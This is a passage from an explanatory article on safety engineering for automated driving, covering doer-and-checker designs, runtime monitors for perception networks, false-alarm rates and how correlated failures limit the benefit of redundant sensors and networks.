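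According to Mobileye, the same arrangement gives a majority vote when the decision is whether to brake. If the camera is the Primary and the radar is the Guardian, the car follows their result when they agree. When they disagree, the car follows the lidar's result, which must match one of theirs because the only options are to brake or not.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* states a theorem about this design. If each of the three systems fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with probability of order ε², because at least two of them must fail to cause harm. A wrong Primary does harm only if the Guardian accepts it or the Fallback is also wrong, and a Guardian that rejects a correct answer does harm only if the Fallback is wrong. If ε is one in a thousand, the combined system's failure probability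 is at most about three in a million.

The theorem gives a good reason to prefer this design to a more cautious rule under which the car brakes whenever any one of three sensors signals it to. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, a report on a talk at the CES trade show in 2025, says such a rule would triple the probability of unnecessary braking. But the theorem does not measure how often any real car fails, and it depends heavily on the failures being independent.

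Mobileye also plans to operate cars itself. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that Mobileye's robotaxis will use independent sensing systems that continuously check each other. In a driverless taxi, the Fallback cannot rely on a person to take over.

### NVIDIA and the Mercedes-Benz CLA

BMW and Mobileye divide driving into perception and planning, so a checker can examine what passes between the two stages. An end-to-end model does both in one large network that turns camera images into a path. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs such a model with a classical driving system that has separate modules for perception and planning. The classical system is part of Halos, NVIDIA's name for its collection of safety hardware, software and development methods.

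Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described the arrangement at CES in January 2026. An evaluator lets the end-to-end model drive when its confidence that the model can handle the situation is high enough, and otherwise hands over to the classical system. This is much harder to specify than checking a path against a minimum distance, because the evaluator also has to detect when a situation is too difficult for the model.

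The CLA's system is Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road at all times and is the final fallback. That makes the pairing easier to accept than it would be in a driverless car, but a good safety record would partly reflect the drivers' work. In its safety report for autonomous vehicles, NVIDIA says that its architecture has diverse and redundant computers, sensors and software. That description of the design does not show how often the classical system catches the end-to-end model's mistakes.

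BMW offers somewhat more. Werling and colleagues explain how to calculate the remaining risk and what evidence the calculation uses. They say that a BMW team analyses every minimal-risk manoeuvre in customers' cars around the clock, and that BMW can switch the system off on particular stretches of road. They say the system is operating "within the expected norms", but they do not give the rates an outsider would need to check this.

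### Measurements with the fallback on and off

An older study, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), measured what a fallback contributes. Researchers at Toyota's self-driving division used 300 hours of human driving to train a network to plan a car's path. A layer of conventional rules checked whether each path was physically possible, obeyed traffic law and avoided collisions. If a path failed, the layer replaced it with the most similar path that passed. The researchers tested the planner in simulation on 80 hours of recorded city driving.

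| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | Network with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

With the fallback, collisions fell by 95%, while passive driving, in which the car went much more slowly than the human driver had and fell behind, rose by 29.5%. The network drove poorly by itself, with a collision about every 11 miles, so the fallback had many mistakes to correct. The car still collided about every 217 miles with the fallback, although the researchers counted any gap under five centimetres as a collision.

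The team also drove the car for just over 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time, far more than would be expected of a system meant only for emergencies. Under IEC 61508, a channel used this often would have to meet the stricter hourly failure limits.

The simulation also left out perception errors. It treated the recorded output of the car's perception system as the true state of the world, and both the network and the rules worked from it. If the perception system had missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian was also missing from the simulation, so it could not record a collision with them. The 95% therefore shows how well simple rules can correct bad planning when perception is right.

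More recent work has the same emphasis. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a car with several layers of fallback. If a new path fails its check, the car continues along the last path that passed. If that is no longer safe, it follows a fail-safe path prepared earlier. As a last resort, it makes an emergency stop without a check. In simulated scenarios modelled on a test track in Karlsruhe, the car avoided collisions even when one of its components issued unsafe commands.

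### The checker has to perceive the world too

A checker cannot reject a path through a pedestrian it has not detected. If the checker relies on the same perception network as the planner, one missed detection can make both fail. If it has its own network, the company has a second unproven network. This matters because perception causes many of the problems. Hanselaar and colleagues cite a study of incidents in which automated test cars stopped driving themselves. The study attributed 14% of them to faults and 69% to functions that worked as designed but were not good enough for the situation.

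Hanselaar and colleagues tested the objection in simulation. They gave a car a driving channel and a simple safety channel with its own perception, and introduced errors into one or both channels. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Error | No checker | Error in the driving channel only | Same error in both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of another car's movement | 78% | 0% | 72% |
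| Missed object | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Object in the wrong place | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Dangerous path | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Like the SafetyNet result, the last row shows that a simple checker deals well with bad planning. When both channels had the same perception error, the checker was almost useless. Designs with a third perception system avoided every collision in these tests, as expected, because the researchers had left the third system free of errors. The simulation could not show how often real channels make the same mistake. Hanselaar and colleagues also warn against generalising from ten test scenarios to all driving.

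In the simplest design, the safety channel prevented the collision, but the car stopped and never completed its journey. When the checker detected a pedestrian who was not there, the car braked at 8 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can. On a busy road, that could itself cause a collision.

The most convincing reply from defenders of safety channels is that the checker has an easier task. Like the safety channel suggested for the pedestrian detector, it may only need to find solid objects with radar or a laser scanner. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses this idea in a car with several AI perception models. A monitor excludes any model that is inconsistent with the others, and a separate path with simpler, non-AI algorithms serves as a backup.

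This reply works for collisions with solid objects, but the rules in SafetyNet also covered red lights, stop signs and right of way. A laser scanner measures distance and shape, so it cannot tell whether a traffic light is red. A checker for the red-light rule needs a camera and probably another network, or a reliable signal from the traffic light itself.

Another reply is to give the checker different sensors. Mobileye separates a camera system from a radar and lidar system so that the car misses an object only if both systems do. Different sensors do fail in different ways. For example, low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. But Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, so both may miss the same broken-down car. They conclude that different sensors can reduce shared failures but often cannot eliminate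 them.

Some companies also restrict the operational design domain. BMW's system is limited to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where pedestrians are rare and the car can stop within a short distance. The simplified product in the worked example does not operate in rain. Hanselaar and colleagues similarly consider designs with a single perception system and no backup planner more suitable for slow vehicles in controlled surroundings, because a very late detection can leave no safe path.

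BMW also accepts part of the objection. It uses neural networks in the safety channel and accepts that they need evidence. Gathering that evidence is still easier than proving the whole driving system safe, because engineers can put an obstacle on a test track a thousand times and count how often each sensor misses it. They do not need such figures for the Comfort Channel, whose driving style may be too complicated to specify. But the safety case depends on how often the three perception networks fail, and above all on how often they fail together.

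## Can a monitor tell when a network is wrong?

If two of BMW's three sensor channels miss an obstacle, voting cannot detect the mistake. A runtime monitor watches a network's inputs, internal values or outputs during use and flags likely errors. It evaluates the network's output about the scene, while the checker in a doer-and-checker design evaluates the action based on that output.

EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a network's inputs, internal values and outputs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues report substantial progress on monitoring inputs and outputs but consider monitoring internal values a critical gap (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, 2026). Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner surveyed the methods and concluded that no single monitor covers every risk (*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*,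 2025).

### Distance from the training images

Some input monitors use simple image statistics. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built one for a network that finds runways in camera images (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). It measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied its pixel values are), and rejects the image if any of the four lies at the extremes of the training data. It can detect an overexposed picture but would probably miss a truck parked on the runway, which would hardly change the four numbers.

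A distance test can also respond to what an image shows. Distances between raw pixels mean little, so engineers usually compare features, the numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for an image. Developers run the training images through the network and average the features for each label c to get a typical point μ_c. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. For a new image with features f, the monitor calculates the distance to the nearest typical point:

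D = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the monitor raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Suppose an image differs from the typical pedestrian by 2 on each of two unrelated features. If the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has one of 0.5, they contribute 1 and 16, so D is 17. The second feature contributes more because a difference of 2 on that feature is much rarer in the training images.

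The test works well if images with the same label form one compact cluster and strange images fall outside all the clusters. Developers can set the threshold so that, say, 1% of ordinary images trigger an alarm. But *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that they cannot set it to catch a known share of strange images, because nobody has a representative sample of everything that might turn up.

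### A record of activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed running the training images through the finished network again and storing the combinations of units that switch on. A basic version works like this:

1. Developers choose a layer near the output, where the values represent high-level features of the scene.
2. They run every training image through the network and write 1 for each unit whose value is above a threshold and 0 for the others. With a threshold of zero, the values 2.1, −0.3, 0.8 and −1.5 become 1010.
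3. They store all the resulting patterns in a compact form.
4. In use, the monitor works out the pattern for each new image and raises an alarm if the store contains neither that pattern nor a similar one.

The last step allows for small differences because a layer of 40 units has about a trillion possible patterns, and a million training images can produce at most a millionth of them.

Even so, harmless changes in lighting can cause alarms. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, considers false alarms on 1% of normal images too many for automated driving. Cheng therefore calculates how far each unit's value could move if the numbers entering the network changed by up to a small amount Δ. If a unit could end up either on or off, the monitor accepts both. This monitor provably raises no alarm for any image within Δ of a training image.

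On a laboratory race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of normal images. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. But the proof covers only false alarms, and the network can still be wrong when the monitor raises no alarm. Some of the monitors Cheng tried had no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised a warning.

### Uncertainty scores and prediction sets

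Output monitors often use the scores z that a network gives to the possible labels. A function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a network scores "pedestrian" at 4, "cyclist" at 2 and "road sign" at 0, the softmax function converts those scores to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A common measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the largest of these values, here 0.133, and the monitor raises an alarm when this measure is high. Ordinary training does not ensure that a network is right 87% of the time when its top label gets 0.87, even though the values look like probabilities.

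Conformal prediction adds a guarantee. Developers take n labelled images that they did not use for training and calculate 1 − p for the true label of each. They sort the results and call the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest q, where α is the error rate they are willing to accept. For a new image x, the monitor lists every label that scores well enough:

C(x) = {k : 1 − p_k(x) ≤ q}

The true label is then in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 images and an α of 1%, q is the 990th smallest value. If q is 0.9, the set for the image above contains both "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever the set does not contain exactly one label. Then errors without an alarm can make up at most 1% of all images, because such an error occurs only when the true label is missing from the set.

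The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new city or a dirty lens breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all images, so the set can be wrong far more often in fog if fog is rare. To hold unflagged errors to one in 100,000 images, developers need at least 99,999 calibration images, and the guarantee doesn't limit the number of alarms.

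Another problem is that an output monitor may have no detection to score if a detector misses a pedestrian completely, as Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM*. In their test, treating a low top confidence score in a frame as a sign of missed objects did worse than chance. They suspect this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the detector scores with high confidence.

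### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A distance test or an activation record detects unfamiliar inputs, but a safety engineer wants to detect errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the two can differ. One network in the study labelled 93.7% of small photographs correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened the images considerably. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would therefore reject a correct label about four times out of five. The network also mislabelled 6.3% of the original photographs, even though they were familiar inputs.

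Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector of unusual images, using 27 collections of unusual images and two network designs. Even when the unusual images came from entirely new categories, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on ordinary images. It missed more when the unusual images were altered versions of ordinary ones. These tests contained many unusual images. On a normal drive nearly every frame is ordinary, so even a perfect detector would probably miss a larger share of the errors.

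Real detectors are far from perfect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would identify dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar image, was 0.537. Guessing scores 0.5. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'.

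One way round this is to train the monitor on the network's own mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did so for a detector that found 64.3% of the people in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Their monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision network and raises an alarm when the two do not match. They compared it with a distance test, setting both to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the images their monitor accepted, but only 65.1% in those the distance test accepted.

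The trained monitor lost much of its advantage on unfamiliar inputs. In rain, snow and fog, it scored only slightly higher than the distance test (71.4% against 68.3%), and on sketches it scored slightly lower. A monitor trained on a network's usual mistakes may not detect new ones.

### Results for cars and aircraft

Yatbaz and colleagues also trained their monitor on mistakes, using those a lidar-based detector made on recorded drives from the nuScenes collection. In 918 of 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. When the monitor caught half of those frames, it also raised false alarms on 24% of the other frames, and when it caught 90%, the false alarm rate rose to 64%.

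For runway detection, Dario and colleagues combined three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude, one used the image statistics described above, and one compared the network's internal values with the ranges recorded for correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, under a strict rule for how closely its box had to match the runway. The table shows shares of all test images.

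| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors caught largely different errors, which is a good reason to combine them. But together they missed more than half of the errors and rejected 39% of the images the network had handled correctly. When the researchers added heavy artificial fog, the image-statistics monitor caught 96% of the errors, but only because it rejected 95% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

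Valentin and colleagues report a much higher AUROC on a similar landing task, 0.96 compared with 0.704 for the lidar monitor. They broke the network's internal values into 512 recurring components, separated those tied to the runway's geometry from those tied to the style of the image, and used 34 of the 512 in a simple classifier. However, they tested it on an artificial dataset, so the result does not show how well the monitor would detect errors on real approaches.

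### A hundred false alarms for every error caught

Suppose a network and its monitor are both much better than these. The network errs on 1 frame in 10,000, and the monitor catches 90% of the errors and raises false alarms on 1% of the good frames. A million frames then divide up like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 90 | 10 |
| Network right | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The monitor cuts undetected errors from 1 in 10,000 frames to 1 in 100,000. But it raises about 111 false alarms for each error it catches. At ten frames a second, the car gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

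False alarms outnumber caught errors because errors are rare, so the imbalance gets worse as the network improves. If the network erred on only 1 frame in 100,000, there would be about 1,100 false alarms for each error caught. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the monitor could flag no more than 0.003% of good frames. Even Cheng's improved rate of 0.125% would mean 45 false alarms an hour.

Showing that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough also takes a lot of testing. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor that applies written rules to a detector's output caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios. That many scenarios can show only, with 95% confidence, that the monitor raises false alarms in at most 3.6% of normal scenarios. In both failures it missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a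 statue, and no rule covered that.

False alarms may also become more common after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that keeps adjusting its threshold during use. In most simulated tests, it raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful attempts, but this rose to 19% to 37% when several conditions drifted together.

### Alarms over successive frames

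A system could wait for three alarms in a row before acting. If the frames were independent, three successive false alarms would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, which means about one unnecessary intervention every 28 hours. The monitor would flag all three frames of a three-frame error 73% of the time (0.9³). Waiting for two extra frames would take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 72 km/h travels 4 metres.

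But successive frames are nearly identical, so an odd-looking building that triggers a false alarm will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of leading to another in the next frame, false alarms come in bursts of five on average. About 46 bursts an hour would then last long enough for the system to intervene. Missed errors cluster too, since a monitor that misses an error in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

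When Yatbaz and colleagues gave their monitor four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, instead of one, its false-alarm rate when catching 95% of the errors fell only from 82% to 76%.

Some networks make predictions that the system can check soon afterwards, such as where another car will be in two seconds. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the errors in such predictions to detect when the network's performance changes. Developers set a limit on how often the monitor may raise false alarms, and a stricter limit usually makes it slower to detect a real change.

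*BATON* (2026) tested how well models could predict when drivers would take over from a driver-assistance system. At one false alarm per hour of driving, which might be tolerable for a system with a human driver, the best model predicted only 28% of the takeovers, at most three seconds ahead. Drivers take over for many reasons besides network errors, so the result is only a rough guide to how well an error monitor would work.

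### The Connected Dependability Cage

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany compare the outputs of different networks and also monitor for unusual scenes. Their design runs several AI perception models that use different sensors, and each model produces its own list of objects. A "Function Monitor" calculates a zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and braking distance, and ignores everything outside it. Within the zone, it compares the type, distance and size of each object across the lists. A majority of the models must confirm an object, and the car leaves out any model that deviates by more than the hazard analysis allows.

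An "Anomaly Monitor" checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. If it does not, the car is meant to switch to a deterministic processing path, which uses fixed rules instead of a trained network. This path groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The car can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop, and a remote operator can step in.

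The researchers tested the monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one scene, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model reported a truck and the lidar model reported no vehicle, so the Function Monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two models there was no majority, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not determine which model was right.

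In the other scene, a person lay on the ground in front of the car, and the Anomaly Monitor triggered a stop. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recorded images, it recognised the person and the alarm no longer occurred. This is weak evidence that the model would recognise other people lying in the road, because it had just been trained on this scene.

These staged scenes give no detection or false-alarm rates. The researchers also did not test the switch to the deterministic path, which would let the car keep driving. The comparison fails if most of the models make the same mistake. The Anomaly Monitor is also designed to flag a cyclist doing a wheelie, even if the perception models have detected the cyclist correctly.

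### After the alarm

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most research on monitors doesn't address what a system should do after the alarm. It could switch to a simpler controller that doesn't need the network, but for many tasks nobody knows how to build one. The usual alternatives are to hand control to a person, who may react too slowly, or to brake hard, which can be dangerous on a motorway.

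An alarm helps little if the system has no safe way to respond. If a monitor catches 90% of errors but the fallback works only half the time, the two together prevent 45% of the resulting accidents. The alarm must also come early enough. A car that needs 47 metres to stop cannot stop in time if a correct alarm comes 30 metres before a broken-down truck. If a landing aid's alarm comes several kilometres from the runway, the pilot can still use other instruments or abandon the approach.

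False alarms can also do harm. Suppose one unnecessary emergency stop in a thousand causes a crash. In the example with 111 false alarms per error caught, the monitor causes about one crash for every nine errors it catches. It makes the car safer only if more than one in nine of those errors would have led to a crash that the stop prevents. Many errors wouldn't lead to a crash, for instance because the detector finds the pedestrian again in the next frame.

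*RESCUE* (2026) calculated a similar break-even point for simulated robots, measured in wasted effort instead of crashes. One monitor detected 88% of a robot's failures, but acting on its alarms would reduce wasted effort only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%.

A milder response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. A car could slow down slightly or leave a larger gap, although this gives less protection when the alarm is real. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest switching to a backup sensor, or using a higher-resolution one to look again at the doubtful part of the scene.

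### Checking the operating conditions directly

Some monitors check whether the system is inside its operational design domain, without evaluating the network. For example, a rain sensor can detect water on the windscreen, and software can use the time, location and car's heading to calculate whether a low sun is in front of the camera, where it is likely to cause glare. These checks mostly follow fixed rules, so a company can verify them with conventional methods.

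Engineers can also estimate how much these checks help. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* gives the example of a system approved only for Germany. If leaving the country accounts for half of all cases in which a car is outside its domain, and a position check detects 99% of those exits, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-domain cases. Engineers can use that figure in a safety case, but they can't use an anomaly detector's success rate on unknown kinds of strange images.

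The position and attitude monitor used by Dario and colleagues is of this kind. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and five angles are within set limits. The stated domain also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset had no weather information. Many of the good images it rejected were outside the domain. The network happened to be right about them, but a company would have no evidence that it could rely on the network outside the domain.

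Operating conditions often change gradually, so domain monitors can give more warning than monitors that detect errors. A driver may have minutes to take over as rain sets in, but only seconds after the car fails to detect a pedestrian. However, domain monitors cannot detect errors that happen in permitted conditions. A rain sensor also measures only the water on the glass, so the company has to test how much rain the network can tolerate and still detect pedestrians.

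## How much does redundancy help if networks share their mistakes?

Monitors miss many errors, so companies often add a second component that does the same job. If each component fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. A company could test each component for long enough to support the 10,000-hour figure, but hardly any could test the pair for long enough to support the 100-million-hour one.

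Two components are independent if a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely. They are not independent if they can suffer a common-cause failure, in which one cause, such as a power cut, a software bug or thick fog, makes several components fail together. Suppose each component fails once in 10,000 hours, and 1% of those failures have a cause that also disables the other component. The two then fail from a shared cause once in a million hours, and by coincidence only about once in 100 million hours, so about 99% of joint failures come from the shared cause. If p is the failure rate of each component and β is the fraction of failures that are shared, the joint failure rate is roughly βp + p².

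| Share of failures in common | Both components fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | Once in 50 million hours |
| 1% | Once in a million hours |
| 10% | Once in 100,000 hours |

Making two redundant components more reliable also helps less than it would if they failed independently. If each becomes ten times more reliable but 1% of failures are still shared, joint failures become about ten times rarer instead of a hundred times. Adding a third component helps very little if the same fog disables all three.

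### Mobileye's bound

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues relied on redundancy in the 2017 paper that introduced Mobileye's safe-distance rule. They wanted dangerous sensing errors to happen no more than once in a billion hours, and calculated that checking this directly would mean recording data from 3.3 million cars for a year. Instead, they proposed three sensing systems, each based on a different technology. Each system decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority.

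Their argument uses two quantities. The first, p, is an upper limit on the probability that any one system misses a danger, which they treat as a probability per hour. The second, c, limits how much more often two systems miss a danger together than they would by coincidence:

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(one misses) × P(the other misses)

If the systems are independent, c is 1. The majority misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it. There are three pairs, and both systems in a pair miss it with probability at most cp², so the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp². The same limit applies to false alarms, so the two kinds of error together have probability at most 6cp².

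To keep misses to one in a billion hours, p must be at most √(10⁻⁹ / 3c). That allows each system about one miss every 55,000 hours if c is 1, and one every 550,000 hours if c is 100. A hundredfold increase in c therefore makes the requirement for each system only ten times stricter, which seems manageable.

But c rises as p falls if the systems still share the same fraction of their failures, so it is not a fixed property of the sensors. When 1% of failures are shared and p is one in 10,000, c is about 100. If engineers improve each system to 1.8 in a million and 1% of the remaining failures are still shared, c rises to about 5,500 and the majority vote misses the target. If each pair of systems shares 1% of failures, meeting the target under the bound would require each system to miss a danger only once in about 30 million hours.

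### The dispute over independence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justified a low c by how the sensors work. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expected it to make cameras miss real objects and lidar detect objects that do not exist. They count misses and false alarms separately, so they still considered approximate independence likely.

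Mobileye later reorganised the idea around two separate channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each of which builds its own model of the whole scene. *True Redundancy* says that tens of thousands of hours of data are then enough to validate a channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensor data early. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works for software bugs, but a single event, such as falling into water with both phones, would disable them together.

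Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions but doubted this one. He said of the assumptions that somebody would have to "demonstrate they are true in practice, not just assume them", according to the Ars Technica article *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*. He also expected the argument to contain false assumptions that Mobileye had not noticed. In the same article, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid objected that the multiplication leaves out possible bugs in the software that combines the two channels.

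Mobileye's later publications defend the assumption mainly by describing the design. The company ran separate development fleets, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar, so each channel had to be able to drive a car alone. Within a channel, it uses different methods for the same task, such as recognising a vehicle by its appearance and locating it by triangulation between cameras. These are good reasons to expect fewer shared errors, but they don't measure c.

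The company has also stated a less demanding target. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires accidents to be at least as rare as with human drivers, and separately requires the company to eliminate unreasonable risks. Independence between systems matters less when the target is the human accident rate. The 2017 paper put that rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Three systems could match it if each missed a danger once in about 30,000 hours and each pair shared 1% of failures.

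### Difficult inputs

Software engineers tried to make redundant programs fail independently long before neural networks became common. They gave the same specification to several teams working separately and combined the finished programs' outputs by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

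Six of the programs never failed, and all the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. This was far more than coincidence would produce, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently with 99% confidence. Although the programmers worked separately, they made mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs were harder than others.

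Suppose 1% of driving hours are in fog, and two perception systems each fail in 1% of foggy hours and never otherwise. Each fails once in 10,000 hours overall. Even if their failures within fog are independent, both fail together in one hour in a million, a hundred times more often than if we multiplied their overall failure rates. This can happen without a shared bug or wrong training image, because fog makes both systems more likely to fail.

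### Networks trained separately

Engineers can vary several things between neural networks, and Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how much each one helps in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. For each pair, they calculated the correlation ρ between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together.

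| What differed between the networks | ρ, letters | ρ, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only chance effects in training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Images, architecture and method of setting the starting weights | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Training the networks on separate images helped, while using a different architecture made almost no difference. Even the most diverse pair was far from independent. Each of its letter networks was wrong about 10% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.58, so when one was wrong, the other was also wrong in about 62% of cases.

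For two networks that each fail with a small probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is about ρp + p². This has the same form as the common-cause formula, with ρ in place of the shared fraction. A correlation measured on networks with 10% error rates may not hold for systems that fail once in 50,000 hours. If the measured 0.58 did hold, c in Mobileye's bound would be about 29,000, and the bound would allow the majority to fail more often than a single system.

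Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the networks to make different mistakes. They added a penalty whenever one network gave a high score to the other's wrong answer. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, raising the accuracy of the combined answer by almost one percentage point while leaving the correlation at around 0.5. Diversity was therefore useful even though the networks' mistakes were still far from independent.

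In another test, the networks viewed three-dimensional digits from up to five directions, as a crude imitation of different sensors. This reduced the correlation between their mistakes more efficiently than the other changes did, but not enough to reduce testing as much as independence would. The researchers warn that the result does not transfer directly to cameras, radar and lidar, which differ physically from one another much more than two views of the same digit do.

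Other experiments also indicate that training data affects how many mistakes networks share. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that errors became less correlated as training methods diverged, and training on different datasets was among the largest divergences it tested. But splitting a fixed set of images between networks makes each one less accurate. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), two identical networks each learned from half of 60,000 images. Together they recognised 99.57% of the test images in one configuration, compared with 99.58% for networks trained on all 60,000, so the second network only made up for the accuracy lost by splitting the data.

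More recent measurements come mostly from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or use the same architecture. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more, even when they had different architectures and developers. If perception networks behave the same way, redundancy will help less as they improve, because their remaining errors will be on the same inputs. This is a guess, because answering a written question is very different from detecting a pedestrian.

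Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic. In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, they argue that diverse networks can help reconcile deep learning with safety standards. The experiments support this if the safety case claims only the measured improvement. Another option is to build one path without a trained network, as *Connected Dependability Cage* does with its lidar clustering. The two paths then cannot share a gap in their training data, although fog can still affect both.

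### Measuring independence, or modelling the causes

Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly, which is the effort redundancy was supposed to save. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated the requirement for two systems. To get the full benefit of redundancy, ρ must be about as small as p, and showing this statistically takes roughly z²/p² observations, where z² is between about 3 and 14 depending on the confidence required. Direct testing takes a similar number of observations because p² is the failure rate the company wants to demonstrate for the whole system.

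Werling and colleagues give an example of how much test data can be saved by assuming that sensors fail independently. Three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. Allowing for the small sample gives estimated miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote then misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by 99%.

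Now suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to two of the sensors at once, perhaps because of dark clothing and heavy rain. This alone would make the system miss about nine times as many pedestrians as the engineers estimated. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such pedestrian, so the engineers probably wouldn't see the problem in their data.

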